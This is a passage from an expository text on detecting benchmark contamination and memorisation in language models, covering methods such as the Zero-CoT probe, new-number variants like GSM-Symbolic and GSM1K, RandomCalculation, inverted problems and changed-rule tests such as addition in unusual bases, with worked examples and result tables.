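This check is also less reliable when questions have been reworded. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each question from a set that was in its training data and let it try 16 times. It found the answer to 38.6% of the MATH questions in their original wording and 19.1% in a new wording. So a model that fails to complete questions may still have seen them in another form.

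### Forcing an immediate answer

Lan and colleagues developed the Zero-CoT (chain of thought) Probe to catch reworded questions. They reasoned that training on a question creates a direct link from its meaning to its answer, which should survive a change of wording but not a change of numbers. Written working hides this link, because a capable model can work out the answer whether or not it was trained on the question.

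The evaluator first makes a copy of each question that keeps the same steps but has a new story and new numbers of similar size. In one example, a stack of six books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so each book has 160 pages on average. In the copy, a stack of five notebooks is 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, so the average is 270 pages.

The evaluator then makes the model answer immediately. For an open model, the evaluator writes the start of the reply, up to where the final number belongs. For a commercial model, the evaluator includes an instruction to write only the answer. If the model does clearly better on the originals than on the copies, it has probably seen the originals. The comparison is necessary because a correct immediate answer does not prove recall. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent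 Reasoners* that models often got about 20% of school problems right with no written working.

For the two-point problem, the evaluator could ask for w and b after one step and then change the second point to (2, 6), which makes the answer w = 2, b = 0.6. One such pair of problems shows very little, so the evaluator would need a few hundred.

Lan and colleagues compare originals and copies on four metrics:

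- Accuracy: the share of immediate answers that are correct.
- Consistency: the share of immediate answers that match the model's own answer after full working. This metric needs no answer key.
- First-token probability: the probability the model assigns to the first token of the correct answer.
- All-token probability: the geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in the correct answer.

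They convert each gap into a score called Contamination Confidence. It starts from the p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no contamination:

- B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p) if p is below 1/e (about 0.37), and otherwise B = 1
- Contamination Confidence = B / (B + 1)

B is an upper limit on how strongly the data favour contamination, and a score of 0.5 means no evidence. With p = 0.05, B is about 2.5 and the score is 0.71. With p = 0.001, B is about 53 and the score is 0.98.

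The table shows the accuracy of immediate answers. GSM8K and MATH questions were in the training data of both models. GSM1K, a set similar to GSM8K, came out after the models were trained.

| Model and questions | Original | Reworded | Renumbered | Contamination Confidence (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% | 0.993 |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% | 1.000 |
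| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% | 0.500 |

The probe separated the known cases well, even after rewording. When Qwen2.5-Math could write out its working, the gap disappeared: it scored 95.8% on the original GSM8K questions and 96.2% on the renumbered ones. Lan and colleagues also contaminated Qwen2.5-Math themselves by training it on six rewordings of half the problems in Omni-MATH, an olympiad benchmark. Measured by accuracy, the score was 1.000 on a sample of 1,000 of those problems and about 0.55 on the half they held back.

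Contamination Confidence is presented as a measure of severity as well as likelihood, but it also depends on the number of questions. In the Omni-MATH experiment, accuracy was 28% on the originals and 18% on the copies whether 50 or 100 questions were used, yet the score rose from 0.58 with 50 questions to 0.79 with 100. The gap in accuracy is therefore a better guide to severity.

The metrics can also disagree. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, both probability metrics gave scores above 0.998, but accuracy gave only 0.52. Someone who saw only the answers would have missed contamination on the benchmark where Wu and colleagues found the clearest signs of it. This matters for commercial models, where accuracy and consistency are the only metrics available. On MATH-500, accuracy gave 0.98 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for GPT-5.1, but the lower score is weak evidence that GPT-5.1 had not seen the questions.

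The probe also assumes that the copies are as hard as the originals. Human raters judged this true of 187 out of 200 pairs. In a small controlled study from 2024, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues wrote 1,000 addition problems in seven wordings and trained Llama-2-7B on 700 of the sums, each in one wording. For some sizes of number, the model did better on unseen sums in one wording than on trained sums in another. A drop after rewording could therefore occur just because the new wording is harder, and an easier wording could conceal contamination.

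Llama-2 is an old and weak model, so newer models may be less sensitive to wording. Changing the numbers remains a problem for any model, because numbers of the same size can require different amounts of work. For example, changing 412 + 365 to 417 + 365 adds a carry.

### How much semantic duplicates raise scores

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66.0% to as much as 87.9%. On TrueDetective, a related benchmark, accuracy stayed between 28% and 30%. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gains extend to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. However, TrueDetective is a weak control because guessing already scores about 24%.

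They then tested a more realistic number of duplicates. They estimated from their corpus search that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They replaced 500 examples in a set of 10,000 with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions, and trained three models on the resulting set. After ten passes through the data, the models scored between 9.9 and 11.4 points higher on the other 125 questions than models trained on clean data.

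For Olmo 3, part of that gap came from a fall in the clean model's accuracy, from 57.4% to 51.0%, between the fifth and tenth passes. The amount of duplication was realistic for any one question, but together the duplicates made up 5% of the training set. The 125 unseen questions had no duplicates, so their gain came from general practice on MuSR-style problems, and it is less clear that 5% is a realistic share for such practice.

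These are code and logic tasks, and even among them the effects varied. Most types of ZebraLogic duplicates made little difference, but one lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Duplicates of MBPP exercises raised accuracy on unseen exercises by 7.2 points. The gain also extended beyond MBPP, with accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, rising from 55.3% to 67.0%.

The figure of 10 to 11 points doesn't transfer directly to numerical procedures. The answer to an MBPP exercise is a program, so a duplicate can supply most of the answer, whereas a gradient-descent exercise with different points supplies the method but leaves the model to do all the arithmetic. Text filters are weak for numerical procedures too, and questions held back from training may still be very familiar. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' criterion, any general program for gradient descent duplicates the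 two-point problem, and a corpus with as much code as Olmo 3's almost certainly contains many such programs.

### Generating new arithmetic

An evaluator can generate problems after the model's training has ended instead of looking for leaks. Wu and colleagues did this with RandomCalculation. Their program takes whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and combines them at random using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It produced 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps.

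A five-step calculation has six numbers and five operations, which allows 101⁶ × 4⁵ combinations, or about a million billion, even if only whole numbers are used. Olmo 3's pretraining text has 5.93 trillion tokens, so a corpus of that size could contain only a tiny fraction of these combinations. But a one-step calculation has only 40,804 combinations, and a large corpus could easily contain most of those. Random generation therefore rules out leaked items only if the problems are long enough.

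It doesn't rule out practice. A model that has never seen a particular expression has still seen a great deal of arithmetic, and it can break a long expression into familiar steps. New numbers don't guarantee execution either. One of the published five-step examples is:

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The correct answer is about 8,586.00037. A model that ignored the middle part and just added 45² and 81² would get 8,586. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers when they trained models on these problems, and their formula gives 8,586 a score of 0.9998 out of 1.

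Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation to explain a strange result from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and the developer's program rewards the good ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training was helping the model retrieve memorised answers.

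On RandomCalculation problems with 5 and 10 steps, correct rewards steadily improved the same model until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought small gains at most, which faded as the problems got longer. When Wu and colleagues rewarded wrong answers, performance collapsed.

Their explanation depends on the training algorithm's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability, here 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random updates tend to cancel out between them. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit has any effect, so the probability rises on average. If a model has memorised an answer, the tokens in that answer already have high probabilities, and random rewards raise them further.

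But the same mechanism would strengthen any habit the model already has. Qwen often writes its working as code, and the share of such replies rose from about 65% to over 90% with spurious rewards, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Shao and colleagues found that code-style working was associated with higher accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that the evidence of contamination in Qwen-Math concerns test sets, and that the problems used for training in its own study are probably clean. Recall is still possible, because a model could learn from clean problems to present its answers properly and then retrieve memorised answers in the test.

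Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give stronger evidence that leaked answers are not the whole explanation. They applied random rewards to saved versions of OLMo-2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, and used newly generated school-style arithmetic problems. For a version from the end of general pretraining, accuracy rose by an average of 4.3 points. For a slightly later version, saved after the developers had begun adding more task-focused data, it rose by 26.8 points from a start of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs on that later version ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

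In another experiment, they replaced the training problems with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The model couldn't have learned answers from prompts that contained no problems, so the training must have brought out an ability that was already there. However, the effect was erratic, with the average change across twelve versions from the later training stage ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

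An improvement under random rewards therefore does not prove contamination. A low score on new arithmetic can also understate what a model has learned, if the model does not yet use it reliably.

### Should practice count as contamination?

Lan and colleagues argue against counting training on renumbered problems as contamination. If a model trained on many such problems does as well on hidden problems as on the originals, they say it has learned to solve that kind of problem, and the probe is right to report no contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a broader objection to their own work, which is that developers may aim to cover every common task in training, and the models could then be useful even if their generalisation is shallow.

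But unequal practice can make comparisons between models misleading. Newer models appear to outscore older ones on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, given the same amount of pretraining computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this advantage disappears after adjusting for practice on the test task. In reply to the objection, Spiesberger and colleagues say that developers who train on every common task should acknowledge that their tests no longer measure performance on unfamiliar ones. They add that filling in between familiar cases, however well a model does it, may not be the same as handling new ones.

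Whether practice on gradient descent makes a test unfair depends on what the score is meant to show. If the claim is that a model can run gradient descent on new numbers, practice is fair preparation. If the claim is that one model learns better than another, both need the same amount of practice before the comparison. If the claim is that a model can follow any procedure in the prompt, practice on gradient descent spoils the test even when every number is new. A model that ignores the instructions and runs the procedure it practised gets the same answer, and none of the contamination checks can detect that.

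## Keeping the procedure and changing the numbers

A new-number variant keeps the steps of a problem and changes its values, so an answer stored from training is wrong.

### Building a variant

The evaluator first turns the problem into a template by replacing some of its numbers with variables. In the two-point problem, the points could become (1, p) and (2, q), with the same starting line and learning rate as before. A short program then picks values for p and q and works out the answer. After one step:

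- w = 1 + 0.1 × (p + 2q − 5)
- b = 0.1 × (p + q − 3)

With p = 4 and q = 9, for example, the correct answer is w = 2.7, b = 1.

The template must also exclude some values that make the problem a poor test. If p = 1 and q = 2, the starting line already passes through both points, so a correct step changes nothing. If p = 3 and q = 1, the slope for w is zero, so a model that wrongly uses the new w to compute the slope for b still gets the right answer. Excluding these two pairs leaves 79 problems with p and q between 1 and 9.

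Keeping the difficulty the same is harder. With p = 37 and q = 58 the procedure is the same, but to find the loss after one step the model has to square 12 and 17.2 instead of 0.7 and 0.9. If it fails, the cause may be a multiplication error.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied this method to GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They wrote templates for 100 of its test questions and generated 50 variants of each, with new names as well as new numbers. For each template, they checked that the original values gave the original answer, and they read ten random variants. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

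One template is about a child's toys. In the original there are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube holds 14 balls. One variant has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, so the answer is 90.

Evaluators can also have people write new problems in the style of the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The writers produced 2,108 problems without help from language models. Other people solved each problem independently, and the team discarded those where the answers disagreed. After a further audit, they dropped more problems so that the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's. The resulting set, GSM1K, has 1,205 problems.

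They then checked the match in three ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1K picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1K problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets. This last check is a useful control because a model that can't have seen the originals should show no drop.

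### What a drop can show

If the variants are as hard as the original, a drop in accuracy suggests that the model relied on having seen the original. If accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need to recall the original, though it may still have memorised it. For example, Qwen2.5-Math's training on GSM8K showed only when it had to answer without written working. An unchanged score also doesn't rule out practice on the method.

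Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1K than on GSM8K. Most Phi and Mistral models showed a drop, while the leading models of 2024, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or none. Each set has more than 1,200 problems, so chance alone rarely produces a gap above 4 points and is unlikely to explain the largest drops.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether leaked questions explained the drops. They measured the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was modest (0.36, p = 0.03) and there were clear exceptions. The Llemma models assigned the questions high probability, and their developers had reported a few GSM8K examples in the training data, yet these models showed almost no drop. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the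 largest drops but assigned the questions relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with step-by-step feedback, which may have passed on solution steps without the questions.

A model whose score drops may still be able to solve many new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1K. The leading models may have shown no drop because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models could solve such problems without relying on it. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data for that model alone.

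Mirzadeh and colleagues drew a much more sweeping conclusion from GSM-Symbolic, that language models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason formally. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the variants than on the 100 originals. Gemma2-9b fell from 87% to 79.1% and Phi-2 from 53% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of variants, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b, but they varied less when only the names changed.

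### How large a gap 100 problems can show

That conclusion depends on differences of a few points, and a test of 100 problems measures accuracy only roughly. For a model with true accuracy P, the standard error of its score on n independent problems is √(P(1 − P)/n). With 90% accuracy and 100 problems, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. A score of 90 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 83% to 94%.

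A gap between two separate sets of 100 problems is even less certain, because both scores contain error. If a model scores 90% on the first set, it has to score about 10 points lower on the second for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. An evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of about 15 points. Detecting a 4-point drop this reliably takes about 1,000 problems per set, and detecting a 2-point drop takes about 3,800.

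*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) applies this reasoning to GSM-Symbolic and finds the spread between the 50 sets unremarkable. For a model with 79% accuracy, independent sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart. Gemma2-9b's standard deviation was 3 points. In separate tests of each model's drop, 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. A test across seven models from different families gave weak evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047, or 0.078 with the smallest model from each family).

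Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the score on the 100 originals as exact. The average of 50 sets has a standard error of only about 0.4 points, so under this test even a drop of 1 point looks significant. But the original score is uncertain by 3 points or more, and generating more variants does not reduce that uncertainty. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

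One hundred templates are enough to detect a large effect. In another version of the test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1%, and all 25 models did significantly worse than on the originals. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis. That is an error in choosing the steps, whereas a new-number variant is meant to keep the required steps the same.

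An evaluator can learn more from the same problems by pairing each original with its own variant. If two models each solve 90 of 100 originals and 84 of the 100 variants, an unpaired test gives the same result for both.

| | Solved only the original | Solved only the variant | p-value of a paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Model B | 14 | 8 | 0.29 |

Model A lost six problems and gained none, which would be unlikely if originals and variants were equally hard for it. Model B both lost and gained problems, as a model making random slips would. Pairing also removes the effect of differences in difficulty between templates, which are large. Gemma-2-27b-it got either every version right or every version wrong on 56% of the GSM-Symbolic templates. Fifty variants of such a template give no more information than one, so adding templates is usually better than adding variants.

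### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the 25 models again and analysed the answers with a method that takes the templates into account. For each model they fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + c × variant + u

Here "variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and u is a random intercept, a separate adjustment for each template. Because u allows some templates to be harder than others, c measures the effect of changing names and numbers within a template. They repeated the fit on 2,000 random resamples of the templates to estimate the uncertainty in c.

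They report the effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change. An odds ratio of 0.5 halves the odds of a correct answer, so accuracy on a template would fall from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to 82% (4.5 to 1).

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant drop, compared with about one expected by chance if changing the numbers had no effect. But only phi-2's drop remained significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, by 5.3 points on average across all 20. Every model answered the same 100 originals, which makes this pattern less persuasive. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than their variants, all the models would tend to do worse on the variants, including any that had never seen GSM8K.

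The variants did contain larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets and found that the share below a given value differed by up to 12 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had examined the sizes of the answers and intermediate results and judged the increase unimportant. In the template about toys that they published, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it cannot produce the original total of 62 or the original 14 balls.

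Długosz and colleagues controlled for this by adding a measure of number size to the regression. The measure is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in the question. The original toy question scores about 5.1, and the variant with 238 toys scores about 7.4. The table shows the eight models with significant drops.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, controlling for number size | Still significant? |
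|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

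Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers account for the significance of the drop in half of these models. They are right about the significance, but larger numbers may not explain the drop itself. For gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it, the odds ratio barely changed but became more uncertain. Phi-3.5-mini is a better example of number size explaining much of the effect.

The new run also casts doubt on some of the original figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues' results table gives identical variant scores for the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models. Base Gemma-7b appears to drop from 50% to 25.6%, and base Llama3-8b appears to rise from 61% to 74.6%. In the new run, Gemma-7b went from 48% to 47.7%, and Llama3-8b fell. These are two of the four models for which ICLR Blogposts found a significant difference. The most likely explanation is that someone copied scores from one version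 of each model to the other.

### Different reasons for the same drop

Długosz and colleagues then changed the eight worked examples that come before each question in the prompt. In two versions, the examples explain the solution in different words, and one of these versions uses the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". In the other two, each example is a Python function. The model then has to write its own function, which an interpreter runs, so the model sets up the calculation but does none of the arithmetic.

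Phi-2's drop persisted with both reworded prompts and disappeared with both code prompts, where it scored 63% and 66% on the originals and 66.6% and 63.8% on the variants. So it could set up the new problems about as well as the old ones, and its difficulty was with the arithmetic.

Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% and 16% with the reworded prompts, and many of its replies were empty. Długosz and colleagues suggest it could not follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, changing the numbers lowered accuracy only with the original prompt, and number size made no significant difference with that prompt. The researchers therefore suspect these two models were repeating patterns from training.

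They attribute gemma-2b's drop to difficulty keeping track of which number belongs to which object, because the drop disappeared when the examples listed the given quantities. But much of the gap closed because the model got worse at the originals. Its accuracy on them fell from 21% with the simpler rewording to 12% with the list, while its accuracy on the variants rose from 10.9% to 14.5%.

Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are hypotheses. They chose the eight models because each had a significant drop in the first test, and effects selected this way tend to shrink when tested again. The models all date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. The profiles still show why a drop alone can't identify recall. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 failed the variant with 238 toys in a way that doesn't require a memorised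 answer of 14. It added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted in the wrong order, and labelled the problem faulty.

### Harder problems and wider ranges

RV-Bench applies the method to harder problems. In *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues wrote 230 small programs that each pick random values, solve the problem and print the question with its answer. Half are based on MATH, a set of competition problems, and half on mathematical exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Each program produces five variants, for a total of 1,150 questions.

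| Model | MATH, originals | MATH, variants | MATH, all five variants right | LeetCode, originals | LeetCode, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 92.5% | 85.2% | 80.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 57.4% | 61.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.8% | 72.7% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 37.9% |

All 33 models did worse on the variants of both sets, with drops of up to 17.6 points. As with GSM-Symbolic, all the models answered the same originals, so slightly harder variants would lower every score. Hong and colleagues adjusted the difficulty by hand and report no significant increase in calculation errors, but their own example shows how hard it is to keep the difficulty the same. The original has a right triangle with shorter sides of 10 and 24, which makes the longest side 26. One variant uses the same formula with shorter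 sides of 16 and 10, which makes the longest side √356 instead of a whole number.

The column for all five variants is the most useful for judging execution, because a model that carries out the procedure reliably should get every variant right. If o3-mini's errors were spread evenly over the MATH questions, it would have got all five right for about 68% of the programs. It actually did so for 82.6%, so its errors clustered in a few programs. For 7 of the 115 MATH programs, it solved the original but at most one of the five variants. DeepSeek-R1 also had exactly 7 such programs, and several other strong models had 6. These programs are good places to look for recall, but if they are largely the same for every model, harder values or a faulty answer key would be at least as likely an explanation.

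Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) tested much wider ranges of numbers in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their dataset, GSM-ALT, has 250 templates with 2,000 variants each, half with values from 1 to 99 and half with values from 1 to 9,999.

| Model | Originals | Values 1–99 | Values 1–9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 88.8% | 52.1% |
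| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 96.4% | 80.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.8% | 73.6% | 34.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 37.3% | 19.4% |

The originals come from GSM8K's training set, which developers are free to train on, so a high score on them isn't evidence of ability on new problems. Even the smaller range of numbers makes some problems harder than the originals. One original asks for the price of 5 kilograms of apples at $2 a kilogram and 3 packs of sugar that each cost $1 less than a kilogram of apples. Its variants only have to keep the price of sugar positive, so a model may have to multiply 47 by 83.

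To separate the causes of error, Yang and colleagues had another language model rewrite each wrong solution with variables in place of numbers. If the resulting formula was correct, they classed the mistake as a calculation error, and otherwise as a reasoning error. This conversion worked about 90% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B's error rate rose from 2.8% on the original problems to 11.2% with values up to 99. Calculation errors accounted for 5.8 points of that increase and reasoning errors for 2.6. Most of the increase was therefore due to arithmetic, but changing the numbers also made the model set up some problems wrongly, which it would not do if it applied a fixed method to whatever values it received.

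### Common and rare numbers

Two numbers of similar size can also differ in how often a model has seen them. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues found that models did better on test items whose terms appeared more often in the training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite this finding as support for their view that models match patterns. A model might multiply by 24 more reliably than by 23 because 24 appears more often, for example in references to the hours in a day or to two dozen.

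This complicates any test that draws numbers at random. People who write textbook problems tend to choose round, familiar numbers, so random variants will contain more unusual ones, and accuracy may fall even if the model has never seen the original. Długosz and colleagues' measure of number size partly accounts for this, since larger numbers are generally rarer. With a public training set such as Olmo 3's, an evaluator could count how often each number appears and match variants to originals on frequency as well as size.

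### Asking for an input instead of the answer

*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger change by hiding one number in a problem, supplying the original answer as a fact and asking for the hidden number. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrites the result as a natural question and checks that it has a single solution. The two-point problem could become "The points are (1, 3) and (2, q), and one step from w = 1, b = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 gives w = 1.8. What is q?" The slope for w must have been −8, so 2 − 2q = −8 and q = 5.

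A stored answer doesn't help with an inverted problem, but the familiar steps are not enough either, because the model has to work backwards. A model that runs gradient descent perfectly might still be bad at that, so a drop in performance after inversion is weaker evidence of recall than a drop on a well-matched variant with new numbers.

Inversion lowered scores in some cases and raised them in others. Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models on six benchmarks, with ten answers per problem. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B scored 96.4% before inversion and 95.6% after, while Mixtral-8x7B fell from 57.4% to 42.9%. On AIME 2025, a competition exam, Gemma3-27B rose from 16.4% to 43.6%. The hidden number in a hard problem may be easier to find or guess than the original answer.

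The most direct sign of recall would be a model giving the old answer to the new question. This happened in 2.9% of answers to inverted MATH-500 problems, 1.1% for AIME 2024 and 0.4% for AIME 2025. In one case the model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, rejected it because a length can't be negative, and then wrote 100 − |−1| = 20, where 20 was the original answer. Zhao and colleagues note that the rate is lower for newer benchmarks, which models are less likely to have trained on, but call the evidence only suggestive.

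A confused model could also give the old answer without having seen the original problem, because an inverted problem includes that answer as one of its given facts and the model could copy it from the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues skipped the rewriting and left the original question in the text, the old answer appeared in 5.7% of replies to GSM8K problems, compared with 1.4% after rewriting. In many of the 5.7%, the model may just have answered the original question instead of the inverted one.

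## Keeping the numbers and changing the rule

Changing the numbers in a task makes a stored answer useless, but a model can still apply the method it has practised instead of the one in the prompt. To detect this, an evaluator can use a changed-rule variant, which keeps the numbers but alters the procedure so that the familiar method gives a recognisable wrong answer.

### A new rule for the two-point problem

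Suppose the prompt tells the model to replace each slope by the square root of its size, keep the sign, and then subtract the learning rate times the result. A slope of −9 becomes −3, for example. In the two-point problem the first slopes are −8 and −5, which become about −2.828 and −2.236. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step is:

- w = 1 + 0.2828, or about 1.283
- b = 0 + 0.2236, or about 0.224

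A model that falls back on ordinary gradient descent reports 1.8 and 0.5. An evaluator can work out other likely mistakes in advance too.

| Answer after one step | w | b | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | 1.283 | 0.224 | none |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 1.8 | 0.5 | fallback |
| Only the sign of each slope used | 1.1 | 0.1 | fallback to another known method |
| Root taken of learning rate times slope | 1.894 | 0.707 | misread rule |
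| Sign dropped | 0.717 | −0.224 | misread rule |
| Slope for w added up as −7 | 1.265 | 0.224 | slip in arithmetic |

A slip typically makes one value wrong and leaves the other correct, whereas a fallback to the old rule changes both to numbers already on the evaluator's list. Over several steps, a model may start with the new rule and then go back to the old one. The correct values after two steps are about 1.526 and 0.416. A model that reverts after the first step gets 1.874 and 0.594, and one that never used the new rule gets 2.05 and 0.66.

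Scoring answers by their loss would again favour the wrong one, because one step of the new rule gives a loss of 3.56, while ordinary gradient descent gives 0.65.

The numbers also have to be chosen carefully. If the points were (1, 2) and (2, 2), both slopes would be −1 and both rules would give w = 1.1, b = 0.1, so the answer wouldn't show which rule the model had used. The original points avoid that problem, but √8 and √5 are awkward to calculate. Moving the second point to (2, 9) makes the slopes −16 and −9, so the new rule gives w = 1.4, b = 0.3 and the fallback gives w = 2.6, b = 0.9. Awkward square roots then can't explain a model's failure.

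### Addition in unusual bases

Wu, Qiu and colleagues ran the best-known early test of this kind in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), giving four models 1,000 two-digit addition problems in each of five bases. One problem was 59 + 37 in base 11, where a column carries when its sum reaches 11 instead of 10. The correct answer is 95, because 9 + 7 is sixteen, which is one eleven and five. A model that adds in base 10 gets 96. They kept only problems whose answer differs from the decimal one, so that adding in base 10 would never give a correct answer.

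A model might also fail because it has not understood the instruction. As a check, the models were asked for the number that follows a given number. For example, the number after 11A in base 11, where A stands for ten, is 120. The table shows the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four models.

| Base | Sums, immediate answer | Sums, with written working | Next-number check |
|---|---|---|---|
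| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100% |

A model that only counts in decimal would score about 50% on the base-9 check, because half of the 200 numbers end in 0, and the next number then ends in 1 in any base. Claude and PaLM-2, from Anthropic and Google, scored 47.5% and 53.5%, so their scores of about 1% on base-9 sums could mean only that they failed to process the numbers as base 9. GPT-4's result is more informative. It scored 90% on the check, so it must have got at least 80% of the numbers that require a carry right, yet it solved only 38.6% of the sums.

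Wu and colleagues found similar drops on ten other tasks. In one, GPT-4 had to predict the output of programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. When it wrote out its working, its accuracy was 73.5% under the normal convention and 24.8% under the new one, although it passed 90.9% of the simple checks. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, because most scores under changed conditions were still above chance.

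They also take the drop in accuracy on longer sums as a sign of memorisation. From two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. But a model could show this pattern without having memorised any sums. If it got each column right 62% of the time, it would score about 38% on two columns and 15% on four. There are also 81 million four-digit decimal sums, far too many for a model to have memorised more than a small share of them.

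### Two formulas of the same length

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same complexity, because developers train them to predict Internet text. For a numerical test, they compared two formulas:

- common: multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit
- rare: multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which has no special use

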